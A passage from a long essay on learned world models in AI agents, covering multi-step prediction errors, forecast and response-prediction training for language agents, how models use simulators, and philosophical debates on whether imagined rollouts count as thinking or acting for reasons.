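In the fidelity test for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the model was given the true history before every prediction. In an imagined rollout, it is given its own earlier predictions instead. If each prediction independently had a 95% chance of being right, 20 in a row would all be right only about 36% of the time. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) points out that errors need not be independent, because a wrong prediction can affect later decisions. If the model predicts a file that doesn't exist, every later step that uses the file can go wrong, though a smaller error such as a wrong colour on a page may never matter.

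Some errors also take several steps to appear. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* notes that deleting a file changes the computer's state but may print nothing. A model can correctly predict the empty response but then describe the deleted file's contents ten steps later. A test of single responses would miss this error unless it included the later step.

Measurements of multi-step accuracy differ widely. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 test on text games in which even strong models often mispredicted a single step if it involved more than a trivial change. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen on their own, such as water cooling. The survey also cites ENACT, a 2026 test that uses physical environments, where leading models did little better than chance at predicting several steps ahead, while people remained highly accurate.

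*From Word to World* (2025) reported more encouraging results. In well-structured text worlds, language models trained as simulators stayed nearly as accurate over long rollouts as over single steps, and a model of about 1.5 billion parameters was enough. In open-ended environments, the rollouts drifted. With a GPT-4o agent, starting rollouts from real search results instead of imagined ones raised their consistency with the real environment from 56% to nearly 100%. A language model can't predict which products a shop has in stock, but given the list, it can predict most of what follows from a click. Consistency also depended on how closely the agent's behaviour resembled that in the training data, much as MuZero's model was most accurate for actions its policy was likely to take.

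These results suggest that the type of environment matters more than the number of steps. Long rollouts can work where a few rules determine what happens, but they need real information where the outcome depends on facts the model has never seen.

Comparing the wording of predicted and real responses can also be misleading. A predicted page might match the real one except for one wrong price and lead the agent to buy the wrong item, and a page with completely different wording might still lead to the right choice. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore proposes judging predictions by whether the agent would make the same decision in the real environment. This resembles value equivalence, which also ignores details that don't affect the choice. In the main experiment, training on this criterion made long rollouts more consistent and mostly preserved single-step accuracy, but the gains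 elsewhere varied. A model tuned to one agent's decisions may also leave out details another agent needs.

### Predicting within the agent's own reasoning

An agent can also make predictions in its own reasoning, without a separate simulator. The Qwen team trained a 35B model only to predict environments' responses, then tested it as an agent with no further training. It improved on all seven benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

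One task in *Qwen-AgentWorld* shows how a prediction can change an action. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. The model without this training predicted that changing the routing settings would be enough, and kept adjusting them until time ran out. The trained model predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing settings. It therefore added the address to the list of valid recipients, and the setup passed every test.

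The team also checked the predictions in the models' reasoning against what happened next on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This share covers only turns in which a model made an explicit prediction, and the two models may have made predictions in different situations. The team calls the increase direct evidence that better prediction caused the better results. The increase is consistent with that explanation, but the training could also have improved the model's general reasoning or knowledge of computers.

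Zhang and colleagues trained a small model with 2 billion parameters to write a short forecast before acting. The forecast includes an imagined course of events, some keywords for its milestones, and an estimate q of the chance of success. During reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward if its keywords turn up in what follows, and another for a realistic estimate:

R = I − (q − I)²

Here, I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.96 after a correct answer and −0.64 after a wrong one. If the real chance of success is 60%, an estimate of 0.6 scores 0.36 on average and an estimate of 1 scores only 0.20, so an honest estimate scores highest on average. Without this incentive, the model could become overconfident, because its actions also earn a bonus when q is high. The keyword reward is a weaker test of prediction because an agent may be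 able to make its keywords turn up by searching for them, in which case its forecast is partly a plan.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained only on examples of forecasts learns to write in that format but not to predict. They therefore added forecasts to the data at an earlier stage, called mid-training, which used 200 billion tokens of agents' records. The following table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions that the model answered by searching Wikipedia.

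| Later training | Ordinary mid-training (%) | Mid-training with forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples without forecasts | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| Examples with forecasts | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| Examples without forecasts, then reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Examples with forecasts, then reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| Examples with forecasts, then reinforcement learning with rewards for forecasts | not reported | 50.6 |

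The first two rows support the argument. Examples with forecasts made the model slightly worse after ordinary mid-training but better after mid-training with forecasts. Reinforcement learning weakened this contrast, because forecasts then helped a little even after ordinary mid-training. The full method also beat the best alternatives by only about two points. On problems from a mathematics competition, it averaged 29.5%, against 28.6% for the best alternative.

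Learning to predict can help an agent even if it never makes a prediction when it acts. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the responses an agent receives during ordinary reinforcement learning to also train it to predict the response to each of its actions. This prediction training has the most weight on tasks where the agent is still failing. It adds about 2% to training time and doesn't slow down the finished agent.

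The main difficulty is that responses contain text nobody could predict, such as order numbers. With the usual training loss, a word's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so an order number with a probability of 1% has almost the maximum effect. Lu and colleagues chose a loss that makes the effect proportional to p(1 − p), which reduces it a hundredfold for that number. With the usual loss, the agent performed worse after the extra training than without it.

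| Success with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (%) | ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With prediction of responses | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| With responses matched to the wrong actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| With random words as responses | 69.8 | 60.8 |

The last two rows show that most of the gain depends on learning which response follows which action, not just on additional text. The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, but a Llama model that solved only 4.0% of the shopping tasks with reinforcement learning alone solved 62.2% when it also learned from the responses. It had almost never earned a reward, so at first it could learn only from the responses.

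Like the driving controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*, the finished agent runs no imagined rollouts.

### Agents that don't use a perfect simulator well

WebDreamer's program sets when to simulate and requires a comparison between options. Qian and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to decide for itself whether to simulate. They compared three conditions using nine models that work with both images and text. The models were not told about the simulator in the first condition, could use it whenever they chose in the second, and were instructed to simulate every action before taking it in the third.

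The tests included four agentic tasks, in which a model had to cross a frozen lake, find its way around a building, control a robot arm or play Sokoban. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The tests also included four sets of questions about pictures, for which the video generator Wan2.1 produced the images the model requested.

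| Model | Used simulator on picture questions (%) | Used simulator in agentic tasks (%) | Agentic success, simulator hidden (%) | Agentic success, simulator optional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7 | 27.5 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 18.1 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.9 | 61.1 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.8 | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.4 | 66.1 | 42 | 38 |
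| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.5 | 6.6 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.6 | 53.2 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 1.2 | 22.1 | 37 | 33 |

Five of the models used the simulator on fewer than 1% of the picture questions, where access to it changed average accuracy by no more than one percentage point. They used it far more in the agentic tasks, but six of the nine did worse on average with it than without it. Llama 4 Maverick lost 8 percentage points, although the abstract gives a maximum loss of 5%. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one or two points. When the models had to simulate every action, average success fell further on all four tasks.

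Since the copied environments made no errors, the failures must have come from how the models used the predictions. Qian and colleagues put the rate of misuse at about 15%. Typical failures were repeating actions, replanning without making progress, and misreading what the simulator showed. The researchers used GPT-4o to help classify the failures, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Models also succeeded less often when they used the simulator more, but this may be because harder tasks led to more simulation.

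The test procedure may explain part of the loss. In the published algorithm, simulated and real steps count towards the same limit, so an agent that simulates more has fewer steps left for the task. This effect would be largest when the agent is required to simulate.

Qian and colleagues also found that the models tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess instead of comparing alternatives. On a question about a picture, a model that starts from a wrong assumption may prompt the video generator to show it, and the generator can produce a convincing image that reinforces the mistake. The researchers suggest having the agent simulate several possibilities and compare them, as WebDreamer does with its proposed clicks.

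Newer models have since replaced all nine, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with them. The GPT-5 models made small gains, which leaves open whether stronger models would use a simulator well. In April 2026, *Agentic World Modeling* still listed when to simulate and how to use the results as central open problems. The nine models had only instructions and examples as guidance, whereas Thinker's agent learned to use its model through reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues propose training language agents in a similar way, rewarding informative simulations and penalizing excessive ones.

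## Whether imagined rollouts are thinking

Researchers have given their agents names like Dreamer, Thinker and Imagination-Augmented Agents. The names prove nothing about what goes on inside the agents, but there is a serious argument that the comparison with thinking is literally correct. It has two premises:

1. Thinking is simulated interaction with the environment.
2. An agent's imagined rollouts are simulated interaction in the same sense.

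If both premises are true, imagined rollouts are thinking. The first comes from psychology and neuroscience and is older than any of these agents. The second depends on an agent's design, so it may hold for Dreamer but not MuZero, or the reverse.

### Craik's small-scale model and Hesslow's theory

*The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) describes how an engineer can predict whether a bridge will bear a train without building it first. She translates the bridge into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction. Craik suggested that the brain does the same with patterns of nerve activity. An animal that carries a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best one and react to dangers before they arise.

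Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, offers a mechanism for this, in a theory he first proposed in 1994 and restated in 2002. He makes three assumptions about the brain:

- **Simulated action.** The brain can prepare an action and stop before the muscles move.
- **Simulated perception.** The brain can activate its sensory areas from within, much as real sights and sounds activate them.
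- **Anticipation.** Preparing an action can set off the sensory activity that the action would normally cause.

A simulated action can lead to a simulated perception, which prompts another simulated action, and so on. This chain has the same form as an imagined rollout.

Hesslow applies the theory to a 1949 experiment by Tolman and Gleitman, in which a rat faced a fork much like the robot's. The rat first explored a T-shaped maze with food in both a dark box on the left and a light box on the right. The experimenters then gave it electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, it immediately turned right, although nobody had punished it for going left. On Hesslow's account, the rat begins to prepare a left turn, the preparation calls up the sight of the dark box, and the fear attached to that sight stops the turn. In the robot's terms, the rat runs a one-step rollout and gets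 a low value.

The evidence for the three assumptions is uneven. Imagining a hand movement activates the front of the frontal lobes, as making the movement does, but not the primary motor cortex, which sends the final commands to the muscles. Imagining leg exercise raises the heart rate in proportion to the imagined effort. One patient with brain damage, asked only to imagine a hand movement, made the movement without noticing. These findings support simulated action and simulated perception. Hesslow acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for anticipation, the assumption that corresponds most closely to a world model.

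His claim is also more cautious than the first premise, because he applies the theory to thinking "or at least some very important kinds of thinking". Even if all thinking were simulation, some simulation might not be thinking. The argument about rollouts requires that simulating an interaction be enough for thinking.

### Creatures that test actions in their heads

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the internal testing of actions central to his account of how minds evolved. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Towers and Trees* (2018), Dennett arranged creatures in a tower by how they produce and test new behaviour. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test an action without performing it. Dennett named them after Karl Popper, who had said that this ability lets our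 hypotheses die in our place.

The robot with Q-learning is Skinnerian, because it has to take the long way a second time before its estimate for that way rises. With Dyna-Q it is Popperian, because one practice step in its model is enough to raise the estimate. Other agents fit the tower less neatly. In Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting game, an evolution strategy selected controllers by their scores inside the model, which is a Darwinian process running in imagination. Language world models take their predictions from human writing, so they share something with the creatures at the top of the tower, which learn through interaction with culture, according to *Some different ways to think*. Dennett (2018) himself calls the tower idealised and oversimplified. The tower gives us good reason to think that internal testing is an important ability, but an agent could have that ability whether or not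 its tests deserve to be called thoughts.

Buckner, in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, makes a more specific claim. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had listed four things that rational minds do and that, in his view, a mind built on learned associations could not:

- produce an example of an abstract category
- combine familiar ideas into new ones, such as a unicorn
- make decisions in new situations by simulating experience
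- tell apart thoughts that merely cause one another and thoughts connected by meaning

David Hume, who explained the mind by association, assigned all four to the imagination but never explained how the imagination works. Fodor considered this cheating. Buckner replies that we can now use neural networks to explain how the imagination works, without assuming any inborn knowledge of particular subjects. Image generators produce examples and new combinations, and networks that predict whole courses of events provide simulated experience. An agent can learn from such predictions offline or use them to choose between options. Buckner finds something much like Hume's solution in Imagination-Augmented Agents.

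Only simulated experience involves rollouts. If Buckner is right about simulated experience, rollouts perform a function that a major theory of the mind assigned to a faculty of thought. This supports the argument that imagined rollouts are thinking, provided that anything that performs the function of thinking is thinking.

### A weather model also simulates

Simulation alone can't be enough to count as thinking, since a weather model simulates the atmosphere in detail and nobody supposes that it thinks. Craik pointed out that prediction is not unique to minds. He gave the example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines several oscillations to reproduce the height of the tide.

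The first premise requires more than that, because it concerns simulated interaction. An ordinary weather model has no input for an action, so it isn't a world model on the definition used here and can't produce imagined rollouts. A flight simulator does take actions and predict their results, but the pilot does the thinking.

A stricter reply is that a simulation counts as thinking only if it guides the choices of the system running it. The flight simulator makes no choices, whereas the robot takes the long way because its rollouts returned 4.5 for that route and 1 for the other. This condition fits Craik's account, in which the animal models its own possible actions to choose between them. Researchers can test for it by disabling the world model, as Weber and colleagues did with their agent, which then played far worse. Many of the language agents that Qian and colleagues tested would fail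 the condition on picture questions, where they almost never used their simulator.

One case shows the limits of this reply. Suppose a computer controls a flood barrier. It simulates the next tide with the barrier open and closed, compares the flooding, and moves the barrier accordingly. The simulation guides the computer's own choice, but most people would hesitate to say that the computer thinks. A defender of the argument can accept the computer as a very simple thinker or add a requirement, for example that the system must have learned its model or be able to cope with many kinds of situation. Such requirements are reasonable, but they don't follow from the idea that thinking is simulated interaction.

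Someone who spends an evening imagining how a lost battle might have gone is certainly thinking, but no choice depends on it. Including this case requires a weaker condition, that the simulation is of a kind that can guide the simulator's choices, even if it doesn't this time. The weather model still fails because it makes no choices, and the flood barrier still passes.

The reply therefore deals with the weather model but leaves it unclear which simple machines count as thinking. This doesn't defeat the reply, because thinking may come in degrees. Craik attributed thinking to animals "on a more restricted scale".

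### Abstract thought

Much thinking doesn't seem to simulate anything. Someone who proves that there is no largest prime number isn't imagining a way through an environment.

One answer is that abstract reasoning is simulation too. *What are mental models?*, a page on the history of the idea, quotes Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as forming a diagram of the premises and performing mental experiments on it. Hesslow also allows simulated actions to be abstract. A person can imagine going to Paris without imagining the movements involved, and immediately see the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, doing a sum in one's head might be simulated writing.

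This answer broadens the premise until it means very little. If changing symbols according to rules counts as simulated interaction, then so does most of what any computer does, and there is no more reason to call rollouts thinking than to call a payroll program thinking. It is safer to admit that some thought isn't simulation. According to the same page, even Craik believed that human reasoning was based on verbal rules. Admitting this doesn't weaken the argument, which only requires simulation to be one way of thinking. A Dreamer agent might then think by simulation but be unable to think in other ways.

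### How simulating differs from observing and inferring

Everything a rollout produces comes from what the model already contains, so it brings in no new facts. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's *Learning through Simulation* explains why a rollout can still be a way of finding something out.

If a wide glass and a thin glass of the same height are filled with water to the same level and tipped at the same rate, the wide one spills first. People often get this wrong, but they often answer correctly when they close their eyes and imagine tilting the glasses in their hands.

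Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that this is neither observation nor inference. The person with the glasses has found out what her own model of movement predicts, which may be wrong, but she hasn't observed a spill. A golfer whose imagined shots always land to the left of her real ones can discover the bias only by comparing the two, so imagined and real shots must provide different information. The person with the glasses hasn't inferred the answer either, because someone who makes an inference has at least some grasp of which premises support the conclusion. The person with the glasses can't say which parts of her knowledge produced the answer (Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this the attribution question) or what justifies it (the warrant question).

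A simulation makes information available to processes that couldn't use it before. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this representational extraction. For example, the robot learned nothing new about the building from its practice step in Dyna-Q, but its policy could now use what its model already contained.

They also name two conditions under which a learner needs simulation. Its opportunities to try things out must be limited or burdensome, and it must be unable to inspect some of its own knowledge. An agent with a neural network as its model usually meets both, since real trials take time and wear out machinery, and the agent can't read the network's weights as a list of premises. It is doubtful that the Dyna-Q robot meets the second, because its model is a small table, and combining two table entries is close to ordinary inference.

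By repeating the simulation with the glasses fuller or emptier, the person can also find out what her answer depends on and learn when to trust it. Over time, this can improve the model itself. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's example from machine learning is Hallucinated Replay, which Erik Talvitie introduced in 2014. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that the long way leads to a vault. Ordinary training corrects this prediction when the robot arrives in the corridor. Hallucinated Replay also teaches the model what to predict after its mistake. If the robot goes on and collects 5, the model learns that going on from the imagined vault yields 5. A later rollout that goes wrong at the first step can then recover at the second.

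MuZero's training similarly corrects predictions that start from predicted states. In Dreamer 3, the rollouts train only the actor and the critic, while the world model learns from real experience. Neither agent varies an imagined situation to find out what its predictions depend on. Their rollouts are therefore more like imagining the glasses once than like the questioning a curious person might do next.

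### Whether rollouts simulate in the right sense

The second premise is that rollouts are simulated interaction in the same sense that applies to people. Hesslow's theory sets a high standard for this, because he says the brain simulates with the same mechanisms it uses to perceive and move, not with a separate simulator. He also avoids the term "internal model" because he thinks it suggests more explanatory power than it has. But he does not object to an internal model that is just a pattern of connections giving the right outputs, and a learned world model is only that.

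Dreamer comes close to this standard. The same actor network chooses actions in imagined rollouts and in the real environment, and it receives latent states in the same form in both. The main difference is that during rollouts a predictor produces these states, instead of an encoder computing them from real images. A language agent that calls a separate video generator is much further from the standard, because the simulation happens outside the system that perceives and acts.

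MuZero is harder to judge, because its latent states need not depict anything. Craik would not have objected, since he thought a model only has to work like the thing it imitates in the respects that matter at the time. The tide predictor's pulleys look nothing like a tide. But Hesslow requires simulated perception to resemble real perception, and de Vries and colleagues found that MuZero's imagined states can be far from the states it computes from real observations. That mismatch is a better reason for doubt than the lack of pictures, since psychologists have long disputed whether people's mental images are picture-like arrays or symbolic descriptions, as Hamrick (2019) describes in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*.

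Hamrick's review lists several gaps between deep learning and human mental simulation. Some of them have since narrowed:

- **Few and poor simulations.** People get a lot out of a handful of incomplete and possibly very inaccurate simulations, while most planning methods needed many runs of a mostly accurate model. WebDreamer now chooses between a few imagined pages, and MuZero learned *Ms. Pac-Man* with six simulations per move. Large model errors remain a problem, and MuZero's search seems to work partly because it stays close to familiar actions.
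- **Breadth.** People reuse and combine their knowledge across very different tasks, while each network model covered one task or a few related ones. Genie 3 and the larger language world models cover far more.
- **Distance from reality.** People can ask what would happen if blueberries replaced the Earth. The networks of the time often failed when a situation was far from their training. A language model can certainly write an answer about the blueberries, but a fluent answer isn't evidence of a sound simulation.

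Hamrick also reports that human simulation varies a great deal. Predictions that support movement take less than a tenth of a second, while rotating an object in the mind can take several seconds. So there is no single human process for rollouts to match. Most of the gaps concern how well or how widely an agent simulates. They are reasons to doubt that agents think as well as people do, but not that they think at all.

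The ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways is arguably part of thinking. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary on Buckner's book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* presented at a 2024 philosophy meeting, argues that neural networks lack this ability. It cites a test of CLIP, a network that matches images with text and that several image generators have relied on. CLIP matched descriptions of single objects, such as "red cube", more than 92% of the time. With two objects of different colours, it was right for only 31% of new combinations. When word order mattered, as in "cube behind cylinder", it got none of the new combinations right. In another test, people judged that only about 22% of 1,350 images by OpenAI's DALL-E 2 matched the descriptions it had been given.

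These tests date from 2023 and 2024. In early 2025, the commentary's author still thought little had changed, but image generators have advanced since then, so the figures can't show what current systems do. They also come from networks that match or draw single images, whereas a rollout predicts the result of an action. The Obelisk Team's experiment with zombies and angels is more relevant, because the test combined elements that neither the agent nor its world model had seen together in training. On that single task, the system combined familiar elements in a new way, though imperfectly.

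Another objection in the commentary draws on Fodor's question of how a history of associations can affect a present thought, so that the idea of a bell, for example, brings up the idea of food. An image generator that draws a convincing bell doesn't answer this question. A world model at least has the right form to answer it, because past experience has shaped its weights, and the weights determine what it predicts from the present state and action.

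### Searle's storm

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". He reasoned that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think.

This is a fair point against a program that simulates a mind, but a rollout simulates the world. Suppose the robot's longer route leads outdoors, and its model predicts a storm there. The storm and the damage to the robot's circuits are only simulated, but the robot really does compare the two routes and take the shorter one. Similarly, a person who imagines the storm doesn't get wet, but we still accept that she really imagined it.

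The reply shows that being simulations doesn't disqualify rollouts as thinking. But more is needed to show that they are thinking, since the flood barrier's computer also makes a real comparison and a real choice.

In his main argument, which doesn't depend on the storm, Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. His answers might look like those of a native speaker, but he would not understand Chinese. In his view, a computer likewise handles symbols by their form, and any meaning they have comes from the people who program and use it. He argued that putting the computer inside a robot would not change this. Even if some of the characters he received came from a camera and some of those he handed out moved the robot's legs, he would still understand nothing.

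So the robot's real turn doesn't settle whether its latent state for the corridor means anything to the robot. A defender can argue that the state is linked to the corridor, because the robot predicts the corridor and goes there, and training changes its model if the prediction was wrong. If what the robot finds in the corridor can show that the prediction was wrong, the prediction seems to be about the corridor. Searle could reply that he might make these corrections too, by following more instructions, without knowing what they were about. He and the defender would then disagree about whether meaning requires anything beyond such links, and better predictions would not resolve that.

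The argument that rollouts are thinking also doesn't address conscious experience. Consciousness is one of the two main reasons a book gives for rejecting the computer model of the mind, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. On that view, all mental phenomena are conscious or could become so, and rollouts are thinking only if the agent could be conscious of them. Hesslow believes that simulation unavoidably produces the appearance of an inner world, but this doesn't show that Dreamer is conscious. His theory explains how something like perceiving can happen when there is nothing to perceive. It leaves open why this should feel like anything, and he accepts that many problems of consciousness are beyond neuroscience at present. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's account covers both conscious and unconscious simulation, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. None of the experiments on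 rollouts tests for consciousness. Anyone who holds that thinking requires consciousness has no reason yet to accept the argument.

### When Dreamer would have been thinking

Dreamer is a difficult case even for someone who accepts both premises, because it runs its rollouts during training, not when it chooses an action. If the rollouts were thinking, that thinking was about situations from its stored experience rather than the one it now faces.

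People also think in advance. Hamrick discusses mental practice, in which people imagine a movement such as throwing a ball and later perform it better. This is part of a wider puzzle about how thought can change behaviour without new information. One proposed answer is that people practise in a model, as Dyna does. Buckner suggests that something similar may happen in daydreams and REM sleep. Aronowitz and Lombrozo note that simulating offline saves time and effort at the moment of decision.

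The comparison fits Dreamer 3 fairly well during training, because it alternates between acting and practising. Dreamer 4, however, finished all its practice before it first acted in the real game. After training, neither agent runs any more rollouts, even in an unusual situation, whereas the thrower can still stop and think if the wind changes.

Suppose engineers copy a trained Dreamer into a second robot. The copy behaves like the original from the start but has never run a rollout. If thinking happens at a particular time, neither robot is thinking when it acts, and the copy has never thought at all. An observer couldn't detect the rollouts used in training from the robots' behaviour, because in principle enough real practice could have produced the same policy. Evidence of thinking therefore has to come from the process that produces a choice.

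The copy also raises a problem for the condition that a simulation must guide the simulator's own choices, which assumes that the same agent simulates and chooses. This assumption is easy to accept for a robot that practises between its own trips, but it is less clear in *World-Gymnast*, where a policy practised in a video model and then controlled a robot arm that had no part in the practice. If anything was thinking in that case, it was the policy during training rather than the arm.

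MuZero fits the argument better in this respect, because it runs its model from the present situation and the results affect its next move. But at least in Atari games, its policy seems to have absorbed much of the benefit of searching by the end of training. Its choices could depend partly on fresh rollouts and partly on what its policy learned from earlier searches.

Dreamer could also be changed to work this way. Its world model and actor are both available whenever it acts, so a designer would only need to have it run a few rollouts from its current latent state and compare them before choosing an action.

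## Whether choosing by imagined outcomes is acting for reasons

A person acts for a reason when something counts in favour of an action, she is aware of it in some way, and she acts because of it. If she takes an umbrella because she expects rain, the expected rain is her reason. Every action has causes, but many of them are not the agent's reasons. A robot that veers left because a wheel has jammed has no reason to go left, although an engineer can explain why it did.

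Habits often lack a current reason too. Someone driving on her day off may turn left towards her office because she always turns left at that junction. She probably had a reason when she first chose the route, but nothing she knows today gives her a reason to turn that way.

Acting for a reason is also different from thinking. A person can think without acting, and can act for a reason with hardly any thought, as when they step back from the kerb because a bus is coming. So even if Dreamer's rollouts were a form of thinking, its later actions might not be actions for reasons.

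Calling a system an agent in the reinforcement learning sense doesn't settle whether it acts for reasons. *Discovering Agents* defines agents more strictly, as systems "moved by reasons" that choose an action because they expect it to lead to a desirable outcome.

### Butlin's argument

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that some artificial systems meet the stricter standard. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he attributes a minimal form of agency to reinforcement learning systems in general, but argues that only those that use a model of their environment to search forward act for reasons.

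Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a minimal agent must learn to respond selectively to its inputs, and that its learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how an output helps bring about later rewards. An image classifier fails the second condition because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The Q-learning robot meets this condition. The first step of the long way gives no reward, but the robot's estimate of that step's value rises to 4.5 because the step makes a reward of 5 reachable.

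On this account, whether a system is an agent depends partly on its history. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is still an agent after engineers freeze its weights, but a network that learned to copy that policy from examples is not, even if the two always make the same choices. A planner that only uses a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing. Dreamer 4 is harder to classify because its policy first learned by copying human players and then learned only from predicted consequences.

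Butlin's argument about reasons adds forward search to this minimal agency. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A reinforcement learning system has goals, because its learning favours whatever leads to more reward.
2. A system that searches forward with a learned model represents which states its actions would lead to and how valuable those states are.
3. It uses these representations to choose an action.
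4. Given its goals, the fact that an action leads to a valuable state counts in favour of that action.
5. A system that represents a fact in favour of an action, and chooses the action on that basis, acts for a reason.

If all five steps hold, a robot that plans at the fork acts for a reason, which is that the long way leads to a corridor with a reward of 5 at the end. A Q-learning robot makes the same turn, but at the fork it has only the number 4.5 and nothing that links the long way to the corridor. Butlin's example in 2022 was R-Max, an algorithm that keeps its learned transitions and rewards in tables and compares all sequences of actions up to a fixed horizon. He described this look-ahead as reasoning.

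The fifth step is the most contested. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that the argument establishes only goal-directed control, the ability to choose actions by the expected value of their outcomes. Parts of a person's brain may calculate the outcomes of possible movements without her being able to experience these calculations or reflect on them. If the fifth step were right, the calculations might turn her movements into actions for reasons. Dung thinks reasons must belong to the whole system. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

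Neither Dreamer nor MuZero can reflect in this way. But Dung presents his proposal as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way. It would be hard to require reflection without excluding many animals. A dog that runs to the door because it hears its owner's car seems to have a reason, whether or not it can examine that reason.

One could also object that the robot never forms an intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts planning how to do it. A robot that replans at every step never makes this switch. The conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* rejects Bratman's view. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model, so that deliberation is part of planning and the agent selects ends and means together. If this is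 right, the lack of a settled intention is no objection to the third step.

Some accounts draw the boundary of agency elsewhere. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essence of agency, so the Q-learning robot would have none. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) takes a more generous view of model-free agents, drawing on Markus Schlosser's argument that habitual actions can be intentional and that a situation can automatically trigger the pursuit of a goal. But Schlosser also requires the agent to have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. The woman driving to her office may meet this condition, because she once decided on her route, but there is no evidence that a trained policy does.

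### Testing whether a rat has a goal or a habit

An animal may repeat an action because it wants the outcome or because it has formed a habit, and in familiar conditions the two can look identical. Psychologists use the devaluation test to separate them:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenters make the food less attractive. They may let the rat eat until it is full, or pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat feel ill.
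3. They give the rat access to the lever again, but pressing it now delivers no food. They measure how much the rat presses.

Withholding the food matters because a rat that received it could learn from new experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without that experience, a rat that presses less must be combining what it knows about the lever with what it now feels about the food. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit.

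According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less for a devalued reward after moderate training or in complex tasks, but tend to keep pressing after extensive training or disruption to the prefrontal cortex. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that actions remain sensitive to devaluation when researchers disrupt part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The rat in Hesslow's maze example passed a similar test.

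Researchers commonly pair habits with model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning. A model-free learner stores a value for pressing the lever, and devaluing the food doesn't change that value. A model-based learner predicts that pressing will bring food and then checks what food is worth now. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed this pairing in 2005, and Dung relies on a version of it. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes the pairing as common but notes that recent accounts question it.

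If the matching is right, it supports Butlin's distinction, because agents that search forward would also be the ones that stop pursuing an outcome when it loses its value. (The "goals" that Butlin grants to all reinforcement learners are something weaker. He says that his account of them isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit.)

### Why the matching may be wrong

In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that habits may not involve value at all. On an older view, repeating an action makes it a habit whether or not it brings a reward. Q-learning doesn't fit this view, because it stops choosing an action when the action's estimated value falls far enough.

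Miller and colleagues describe a model with two controllers, one that calculates values and one that strengthens actions the agent takes often. In a simulation, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did, until the probabilities reversed after 1,000 trials. The value-based controller soon came to favour B, but the habit controller began to do so only after the agent had chosen B consistently for a long time.

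Evidence from the brain also fits poorly with matching habits to model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning. Habits and goal-directed behaviour depend on fairly separate circuits, but model-free and model-based learning seem to use largely the same ones, mostly those involved in goal-directed behaviour. Dopamine neurons once provided the strongest evidence for model-free learning in the brain, because their activity resembles the error signal such learning uses. In later experiments, they also responded to unexpected sensory details that made no difference to the reward. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose many of these neurons, rely less on model-based control but are relatively unimpaired at learning habits.

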